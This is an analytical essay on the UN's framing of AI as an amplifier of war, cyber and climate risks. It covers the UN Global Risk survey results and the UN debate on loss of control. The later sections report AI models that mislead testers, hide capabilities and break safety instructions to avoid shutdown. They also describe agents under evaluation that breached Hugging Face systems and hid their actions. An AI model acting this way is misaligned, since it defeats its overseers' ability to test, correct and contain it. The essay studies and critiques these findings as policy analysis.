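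The UN has no scientific body to test such reports, because the General Assembly limited the Scientific Panel to AI outside the military domain. The Panel's report comes closest to hard evidence on cyberattacks, which both criminals and armies carry out. On a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year. One model found a flaw that had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders benefit from the same ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with AI's help, 423 in April 2026. Whether AI makes attacks on hospitals and power grids more damaging therefore depends partly on how quickly their operators install such fixes, which is likely to take longer in poorer countries with few specialists.

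None of this shows that AI has made wars more common. Wars have many causes, and today's wars would involve remotely piloted drones even without AI. A narrower claim can be defended, that AI makes fighting faster, gives more people new capabilities and makes it harder to establish who is responsible. "Amplifier" fits that claim because an autonomous weapon does its intended harm only when somebody has an enemy to use it on. The word fits less well for responsibility. Commanders have always made excuses, but a weapon that chooses its own targets can create a new problem by leaving investigators with no human decision to examine.

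### Climate change

The UN's Advisory Body listed AI's heavy use of resources among its risks and better management of electricity grids among its benefits. Much of the evidence for benefits concerns coping with climate change rather than slowing it. The UN's Scientific Panel described systems that combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to predict food shortages, so that aid agencies can hand out cash before a harvest fails. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that acting on such warnings improves households' diets and leaves fewer of them skipping meals or selling their belongings.

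Training AI models and answering each request takes electricity, and emissions rise where power stations burn coal or gas to supply it. More efficient chips help, but they also make AI cheaper to use, so people may use it so much more that the electricity saving disappears. The Panel warned of this "rebound" effect but did not estimate its size.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase.

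The world uses about 28,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Data centres used a little under 2 per cent of that in 2025 and are projected to use about 3 per cent of a larger total in 2030. The projected five-year increase of about 515 terawatt-hours is roughly half the growth in world demand in 2024 alone. Air conditioning uses several times as much electricity as data centres. On these numbers, AI is a fast-growing but still minor contributor to global warming, and a modest improvement in how the rest of the economy uses energy could outweigh it.

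Data centres burden some local grids more heavily than a global average suggests. The IEA found that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. Residents there may face a serious strain on their power supply even if the effect on world temperature is slight. In July 2025 Guterres called on every major technology firm to run all its data centres on renewable power by 2030. If firms complied by building new wind and solar farms, they would remove most of the emissions from running the machines, but if they bought existing clean power, other customers might use more gas-fired power. Neither approach would do much about water use, mining or discarded hardware.

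Calling AI an amplifier of climate change is accurate but not very informative, since steel, aviation and anything else that adds emissions also amplify it. Guterres came closer to the original, military sense of "threat multiplier" in November, when he spoke of inflamed tensions within communities and between countries. The claim about communities is easy to believe because power grids are strained. The claim about countries has less support, and the Scientific Panel itself described the geopolitics of critical mineral supply chains as "underexamined".

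## Where AI ranks among global risks in the UN's surveys

The UN has twice asked people around the world to rate AI alongside war, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. These surveys are the UN's main evidence for two premises of the amplifier argument: that crises are connected and that institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops. They measure opinion, so they cannot show how AI affects a ceasefire or a power grid.

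### Seventeenth out of 28

The United Nations (2024) ran the first survey online from February to May 2024 and released the results in July 2025 as its first Global Risk Report. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of the responses it discarded had left much of the questionnaire blank. Each member state could give one official response, and 83 of the 193 gave a usable one. Risk experts and academics made up 39 per cent of the sample, and civil society organisations made up 35 per cent.

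Respondents rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the effects would be if it happened, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The UN combined the two ratings into a score for "importance". It did not publish the formula, but the scores are consistent with multiplication, which gives a range from 1 to 49. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and an event in space, such as a solar storm or an asteroid impact, came last with 23.4. "AI and frontier technologies" came 17th with 31.0, in a crowded part of the list:

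| Rank | Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Collapse of the rule of law | 32.0 | 4.5 | No |
| 14 | Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 15 | Global financial crisis | 31.6 | 4.6 | No |
| 16 | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| 17 | AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 18 | Spread of armed and criminal groups | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
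| 19 | Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 20 | Collapse of social cohesion | 30.4 | 4.2 | No |

AI's rank of 17th means little more than that it falls somewhere in the lower middle, since only 1.6 points separate 13th place from 20th. Its score corresponds to average ratings of about 5.6 for both likelihood and severity. AI would have overtaken the collapse of the rule of law if one respondent in five had rated it one point more severe, and would have dropped to 20th if one in eight had rated it one point less severe. The UN gave no margins of error, which would have been hard to interpret anyway because it did not choose its respondents at random.

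AI's rank in the survey depends on who answered. About 46 per cent of respondents came from Europe and Northern America, where AI was outside the top ten. It was in the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in Northern Africa and Western Asia, but only about 14 per cent of respondents came from those two regions. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia alone has more than a quarter of the world's people, so AI might well have ranked higher if the UN had weighted the answers by population.

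AI did rank first on one measure, the share of respondents who expected a risk to do significant harm to a large portion of humanity in one to seven years. The share was 42 per cent for AI, 41 per cent for a new pandemic and 38 per cent for a cybersecurity breakdown. Respondents could choose only one period for each risk, so the 84 per cent who thought that false information was already doing such harm could not also choose the next seven years. AI therefore led among dangers that people considered close but not yet present. At most 58 per cent could have thought that AI was already doing harm on that scale, even though Guterres had been describing it since 2023 as a force that was making current crises worse.

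### Why AI counted as a Global Vulnerability

The UN calls a risk a Global Vulnerability if respondents rated it important and rated multilateral institutions, such as the UN, poorly prepared for it. To measure preparedness, the UN asked how well these institutions could identify a risk before it became a serious threat, make it less likely, and limit the damage if it happened. Respondents again answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the preparedness score is the average of the three answers.

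Eleven of the 28 risks qualified. The UN put AI in a "technological cluster" with cybersecurity breakdown and technology-driven power concentration, and wrote that institutions were struggling to catch up with rapid advances in all three. Climate inaction ranked first in importance but did not qualify because it also ranked first in preparedness, at 4.8.

AI's preparedness score was 4.1, compared with an average of 4.3 for all risks. Nearly all of that gap comes from the question about identifying risks, on which institutions scored 4.2 for AI and 4.7 overall. For reducing the likelihood of harm, they scored 4.0 on AI and 4.1 overall, and for limiting the damage they scored 4.1 on both. Respondents seem to have thought that the UN and similar bodies were worse than usual at identifying AI risks but about as good as usual at dealing with them. If they were right, the UN needed something like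 the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly established a month after the report came out, more than it needed better emergency response.

The numbers are too rough to support much more than that. Each respondent assessed preparedness for only five randomly assigned risks, so AI's score is based on about 200 people, and a gap of 0.2 points could be due to chance. It is also unclear how the UN separated Global Vulnerabilities from ordinary risks. The spread of armed and criminal groups scored at least as high on importance as technology-driven power concentration and lower on preparedness, yet only power concentration was listed as a Global Vulnerability. No consistent rule based on those two scores alone could produce that result.

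The preparedness score has a more basic limitation as evidence that institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops. It measures people's confidence in institutions, and only at one point, the spring of 2024, so it cannot show which is changing faster.

### What respondents were rating

The full name of the AI risk was "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies". The UN defined it as the adverse effects, intentional or not, of progress in AI and related technologies on societies and ecosystems, and gave inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation as examples. All four problems are older than AI and fit the view of AI as an amplifier. The definition does not mention loss of control but could cover it, because it includes unintentional effects and its list of examples is explicitly not exhaustive.

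Two respondents could both give AI a 6 for likelihood, one thinking of software that rejects job applicants from minorities and the other of a system that nobody can switch off. Their answers would be identical in the data, so a high score for AI could come from people who see it as an amplifier or as a standalone risk.

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the list had separate entries for misinformation and disinformation (3rd), rising inequality (5th) and large-scale war (10th). A respondent who thought AI was dangerous mainly because it worsened these three risks could reasonably have rated them high and AI moderate. AI's 17th place is therefore compatible with the view that AI matters mainly because it amplifies higher-ranked risks.

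The importance score also works better for familiar harms than for extreme ones. A respondent who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but would be as bad as possible might answer 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 14. Another who is certain of moderate harm might answer 7 and 5, for a score of 35. The severity scale stops at "extremely severe", so human extinction can score no higher than a disaster that kills a few million people. The results therefore poorly represent the concerns of people who worry about AI mainly because of a small chance of an enormous loss.

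Another problem is that the UN combined AI with other new technologies, which may have lowered AI's position in its list. The World Economic Forum separates them in its own risk survey, where respondents ranked AI 5th and other frontier technologies 25th over a ten-year horizon. The time horizon also matters a lot, since the Forum's respondents ranked AI only 30th over two years.

The best clue to what people feared from AI in 2024 is the Advisory Body's poll of AI specialists, which covered different AI harms separately and took place as the Global Risk survey was ending. Far more of the specialists were worried about inequality and damage to information than about unintended harms, the category closest to loss of control. If respondents to the larger survey thought the same way, AI's score mostly reflects fears that AI will amplify other crises.

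That is far from certain, because most people in the Global Risk survey were not AI specialists. The poll also asked about the next 18 months, which probably steered respondents towards harms that were already visible, such as fake videos, whereas the Global Risk survey asked about harm by 2050.

### Asking what makes a crisis worse

One part of the first survey could have directly tested the view that AI amplifies other risks. For each of their five assigned risks, respondents had to name one other risk that was most likely to cause it, one that would most worsen its impact, and one that was most likely to follow from it. The second question almost defines amplification, so if AI is a threat multiplier, people should often name it as the risk that would most worsen disinformation, inequality or war.

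The UN did not publish the answers to that question separately. It published a map of the connections among all 28 risks and a list of the ten with the strongest connections, along with the risks each was thought to set off. Geopolitical tensions led the list with a strength of 155, followed by climate inaction with 143 and biological risks with 125. AI is not among the ten and appears only as an effect of another risk, the reverse of what one would expect if AI amplified other risks.

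This is some evidence that people in 2024 did not see AI as a leading driver of other crises, but it is weak because respondents could name only one risk each time. Hardly anyone would name a danger that made ten crises slightly worse but wasn't the worst influence on any of them, even though it would clearly be a threat multiplier. When asked what would most worsen a large war, most people would probably choose geopolitical tensions or weapons of mass destruction, even if they also expected AI to make the war faster and deadlier. The separate answers would still be worth publishing because they would show whether AI ranked second or was hardly chosen.

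The same questions are the UN's main survey evidence that crises are connected. In its first report, the UN described risks as part of a web of interactions that "amplify and accelerate one another". The second survey found 705 connections, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), which reprints an article from the UN's news service. With 28 risks, there are 756 possible one-way links from one risk to another. If the UN counted such links, respondents drew 93 per cent of them, which mostly shows that someone in a large group will connect almost any two risks. The UN also asked respondents for a connection each time, which assumed that connections exist.

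The strength of particular connections is more informative. In both surveys the strongest was between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war, which is unsurprising. The pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022 are better evidence that crises spread, because in those cases events in one sector actually affected another.

### The "status quo" scenario

The first report ends with four scenarios for the years to 2050, each with a different level of international cooperation. The UN presented them as explorations, not predictions. In the "status quo" scenario, cooperation stays as slow and uncoordinated as it is now, and a single piece of disinformation causes problems in every other area.

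In one scenario, a convincing series of videos goes viral, showing a country preparing for war against an ally. The makers quickly translate the videos into local languages, and countries with weak digital education and security cannot tell that they are fake. Trust falls within and between countries. Many governments cut their digital, satellite and communication networks off from one another, and cyberattacks increase. Governments treat disinformation as a matter of national security and invest heavily in new technologies and data centres, which need more fossil fuels and rare earth minerals and create pollution and electronic waste. Because countries no longer trust the information they share, the world also becomes more vulnerable to pandemics and large conflicts.

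This story illustrates the amplifier view and includes most of the links that Guterres would later make between AI and other crises, but it never mentions AI. Readers have to infer that AI made the videos convincing and easy to translate, or that the new data centres would run AI. Skilled human forgers and translators could have caused the same events, though more slowly.

The other three stories do mention AI, as a useful tool. In the most pessimistic one, countries and companies that can monitor the environment with satellites and AI protect their own people and use their advantage to gain power elsewhere, so AI widens inequality. In the two optimistic ones, cooperation leads to better AI, among other benefits. No story begins with an AI system failing or escaping control. The UN represented the technological cluster with a worldwide cybersecurity breakdown, which governments and companies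 fix within hours.

### The second survey

The UN published its second Global Risk Report on 15 September 2026, after surveying 1,300 people from 155 countries, up from 136 countries in the first edition. In its summary, the UN states that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply". The summary does not give a new rank for AI's importance, previously 17th. The regional results suggest a broad rise. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, and worries about AI and the power of technology companies grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

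Respondents to the survey still rated climate inaction the most important risk, but many readers will have learned from news coverage that war is now the world's greatest fear. The UN's own news service put this in its headline and wrote that large-scale war "tops their list of fears". dpa-AFX's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) repeated the claim, which is wrong if "greatest" means most important. The UN article acknowledges climate inaction's higher rating further down, and EcoAvant's *Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026), a Spanish environmental outlet's report, gave the correct order in its headline.

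The confusion probably comes from war's rise of 16 places, the largest of any risk. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) shows that this rise was in imminence, meaning how soon people expect war. War could not have risen 16 places in importance, because it already ranked 10th in 2024. In the new survey, 36 per cent of respondents expected large-scale war to harm a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years.

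AI ranked 24th of 28 risks on preparedness, down from about 21st in the first survey. Cybersecurity breakdown ranked 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. AI's drop supports the premise that institutions are falling behind, especially since the UN had created the Scientific Panel between the two reports, but it may mean almost nothing, because only about a tenth of a point separated 21st place from 24th in 2024. Guterres's foreword also reports that people see the institutions expected to respond as less able to act than two years earlier, so some of AI's low ranking may reflect a loss of faith in the UN rather than anything about AI.

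Other surveys in the same year produced a different order. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts polled for the insurance company AXA named AI as their top concern, ahead of climate change. These rankings reflect respondents' concerns rather than measure how dangerous AI is, and a risk manager at an insurer may have different concerns from a campaigner at a development charity.

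Public attention can also shift these rankings when the danger has not changed. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places between the two UN surveys, although biodiversity did not recover in that time, and pandemics dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN cautioned that environmental risks had become less visible without becoming less dangerous. Attention can raise a ranking too. AI systems became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, which is a good reason to be more concerned, but they were also constantly in the news. The UN could learn more from a third survey if it listed loss of control of AI as a separate risk, because people who fear it now have to give the same answer as people who fear biased software.

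## How the UN weighs the danger of losing control of AI

The case for treating AI as one part of crisis management holds only if AI adds no major danger of its own, a premise that no UN text states. Loss of control challenges that premise most, because a system that pursues its own goal and resists being stopped can do harm even when there is no war or pandemic for it to worsen. In 2023, Guterres passed on a warning of this kind from AI's developers. The UN's expert advisers have since taken the danger increasingly seriously, though they still disagree about how much attention it deserves.

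### The Advisory Body leaves the question open

In its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said it had consulted some people who expected boundless goods from ever-cheaper AI and others who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". In a footnote, it cited a one-sentence 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In that statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Advisory Body wrote that it did not know which future was more likely, and it chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

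That choice was defensible for a group with a year to work, but it confuses how well a danger is understood with how close it is. AI specialists were divided in the Advisory Body's own poll. Only 42 per cent were concerned or very concerned about the item that gave loss of human control over agents as an example. Sixteen per cent were very concerned, and 14 per cent were not concerned at all. By contrast, 51 per cent were very concerned about damage to reliable information.

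Given this uncertainty, the Advisory Body considered proposing an international agency for AI but decided against it for the time being. It added that AI might eventually need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and compared this to the regimes that limit chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But it described the trigger only as risks becoming "more acute". When an incident occurred two years later, governments had no agreed way to judge whether it was acute enough to justify such an institution.

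### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

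Misalignment shares the security domain with cyberattacks, fake media and electronic waste. The summary of that domain warns that AI can "amplify existing threats" and then lists four prominent alignment risks: bias, deception, sycophancy and, last, loss of control.

The Panel gave loss of control more prominence in its discussion of AI agents, where it is the first of nine points. Agents are useful because they act with little supervision, so their developers have to rely on tests to predict how they will behave. But some models can tell when they are being tested, and some mislead their testers, so a model could pass a safety test while hiding what it can do. AI reportedly writes 75 per cent of developers' new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel added that systems that might eventually outsmart people will be harder to control.

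The evidence gets thinner further along this chain. On one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel called these results a floor because models had improved since. It also reported that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but gave no figures for how often this happened or how hard the experimenters had pushed the systems to do it. The finding shows that such behaviour is possible, but is weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use.

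It is hard to tell how confident the Panel was because, unlike the UN's climate scientists, it did not attach graded terms such as "high confidence" to its findings. It gave examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, environmental harm and AI-assisted biological weapons. Loss of control is not among them, which might mean that members thought the evidence was good enough, or only that they chose other examples. The Panel's firmest claim is that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives a similar central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

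Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, was blunter. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause a catastrophe, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) led with this lack of a guarantee.

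The words "on its own" contradict the premise that AI adds no major danger of its own, but they do not disprove it. Astronomers cannot guarantee that no large asteroid will hit the Earth this century either, but they can estimate the odds. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, so anyone who relies on the premise is assuming something that the Panel's scientists could not confirm.

According to the UN's machine-generated transcript of the launch, Bengio said he was agnostic about how soon AI might design better versions of itself. He said some people in the industry expected this within 18 months to two years. He wanted governments to choose policies that would work whether progress stalled or accelerated.

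His co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, had different priorities. Her three main points to reporters were that the pace of progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. But she worried most about what happens to a society whose information is poisoned, which she had lived through in the Philippines. She said generative AI follows the same playbook as before, only faster, cheaper and more personalised, which comes close to describing an amplifier. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, emphasised other risks in a UN statement, warning that AI could displace workers and widen inequality.

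These differences matter less than they seem to, because all 40 members had to agree on one text. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, the passages on loss of control deserve more weight than their length suggests. But the members wrote the report in about six weeks, so they had little time to examine the evidence behind each claim.

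### The Hugging Face incident

In July, the Panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its short "thematic briefs", but the first brief, released on 21 September 2026, covered a different subject. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Bengio explained the brief's main finding in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). He said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it and operated in an environment that let it do so. All three conditions, he said, had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory.

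If the danger requires all three conditions, removing any one should prevent it. The Panel's immediate lesson, about the environment, was that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not improving as fast as capabilities. Its graver lesson, about goals, was an inference that current training methods can leave agents with goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security would still help, but it might stop working once agents understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them.

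The Panel distinguished what had happened from what might happen, and argued that the mechanisms behind what had happened could create more serious risks in more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

OpenAI's staff failed to constrain the agents, which is part of what the Panel means by loss of control, but people did halt the incident. The press release therefore says only that risk factors for loss of control came together, not that control was lost.

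The origin of the harm matters more to the amplifier argument than its size. No war, election or shortage led to the breach, and it would not have happened without the AI agents, so it is a standalone risk by the definition used here. It shows that AI can cause harm of its own, but not yet that the harm can be major. That conclusion still requires extrapolating from one incident and from research on misaligned agents.

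Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, this makes a company's misbehaviour look like a technical mystery that needs a computational fix, and sidelines the established remedy of holding companies liable.

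They have a strong point about responsibility. A company decides how to train an agent, what it can reach and when to test it, so corporate decisions lie behind at least two of the three conditions. But liability and alignment research are compatible. Making OpenAI pay for a breach would give it a better reason to prevent the next one, but it would still need to know how. If the Panel is right that nobody has a reliable method of control, even a careful company could fail. The Panel also looked beyond the model. It pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and said that these would need to cover the whole system around an AI.

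### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown two months later, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year. Xinhua reported that he also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), his aim was to ensure that humanity retains control over the technology.

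This is a change from 2023, when he attributed the gravest warning to AI's makers. In Barbados he gave human control as a reason for his own proposal, and his request for reports of near misses closely matches the practices that the Panel had recommended studying. But loss of control was not among the three risks to peace that he named to the Security Council the next day.

The summit's results were similarly mixed. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. These last two measures address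 inequality. Access to computing power does not make an AI agent controllable, but the measures could help with safety if poorer countries used the chips and staff to test models themselves.

Guterres's one-year deadline falls in November 2027, after his term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor has made no promise to keep it.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

People who worry most about misalignment can complain that the amplifier framing gives it too little attention. The Advisory Body's list of vulnerabilities had no entry for loss of control, the UN's global survey did not mention it in its definition of AI risk, and the Panel's July report listed it alongside electronic waste. An official who reads these texts could reasonably conclude that reducing inequality and disinformation would deal with most of the danger. If the Panel is right, that would be a serious mistake,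 because neither policy changes how companies train agents.

This complaint has been harder to sustain since September, because the Panel's first brief was about loss of control. But that choice opened the Panel to criticism from the other side. Tucker and colleagues asked why it had started with this incident rather than another. At the July launch, Ressa had mentioned a big discussion about a brief on children, for whom the harms are already well documented.

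The broader objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in March 2023 that a focus on hypothetical risks ignored the actual harms of AI systems already in use. Researchers can test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, a 2025 PNAS paper by University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall,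 participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about the UN, because institutions may face a trade-off that individuals do not. People can read a few headlines and form an opinion with little effort, but a panel of 40 volunteers can write only so many briefs in a year, and diplomats can negotiate only so many texts. The Panel's choice of first brief is a small example, though one brief about a new incident is hardly neglect, since the July report had discussed discrimination, child safety and disinformation at length.

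### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes both decisive and accumulative risks seriously. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. Each harm weakens the institutions that would normally contain the others, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

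On this view, the harms that Guterres usually describes could add up to an existential risk even if no AI system goes rogue. The idea resembles his account of global shocks that worsen one another.

Kasirzadeh's distinction complements the one between amplifiers and standalone risks, because hers concerns how a catastrophe unfolds and the other concerns where it starts. AI can amplify a crisis suddenly, as when a faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear war between hostile states. Loss of control is a standalone risk, but it could come about gradually if companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI agents until nobody can take them back. Because this could happen without a dramatic breach, the UN could miss it if it watches only for incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

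The accumulative view is hard to test because almost any harm could be a step towards collapse, and societies have recovered from plagues, depressions and world wars. To be useful to policymakers, it needs measurable signs that institutions are losing their ability to recover, which neither the Panel nor the UN's opinion surveys have yet provided. It is still a good reason not to make officials choose between addressing gradual and sudden catastrophe. Repairing institutions can slow a gradual catastrophe, but preventing a sudden one requires testing and containing AI systems beforehand.

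### Objections to the UN's role

Even people who accept the danger may doubt that the UN should deal with it. The United States is the most important objector. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members, two of whom are American. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the Associated Press, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

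Washington objects specifically to international control of AI, since it has intervened at home. At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the American government had just restored access to two advanced models that it had withdrawn, and asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Another reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years describing a problem without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and that governments have a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, for deciding what to do.

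This is a fair answer to the charge that the Panel dictates policy, but it does not defend Guterres, whose call for independent oversight goes well beyond supplying evidence. American opposition is also a bigger obstacle on loss of control than on inequality. Other countries can pool chips or train engineers without the United States, but they cannot inspect models in American companies' laboratories unless those companies or the US government agree.

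The Panel's independence is also open to question. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He also described UN agencies that compete for donors' money and try to expand their mandates. Governments therefore wanted to limit the UN to administrative help and were unwilling to give that job to its digital technology office alone.

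The UN answers that members serve in a personal capacity, the secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and their findings need no UN approval. But Gill and the digital technology office coordinate that secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. These rules also don't address members' ties to industry. The September brief shows no obvious sign of industry influence, since its immediate lesson about neglected security embarrasses OpenAI. But Tucker and colleagues would say that a company may prefer a debate about alignment to one about liability.

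Oweke's point about scrutiny is a more serious problem for the case against the amplifier view. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, partly so that experts and governments can review drafts. The AI Panel reports every year, and its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Its brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN system's strongest text on loss of control, came out as an "advance unedited version" within months of the incident. The same claims could get a fuller review in the Panel's next annual report, due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.
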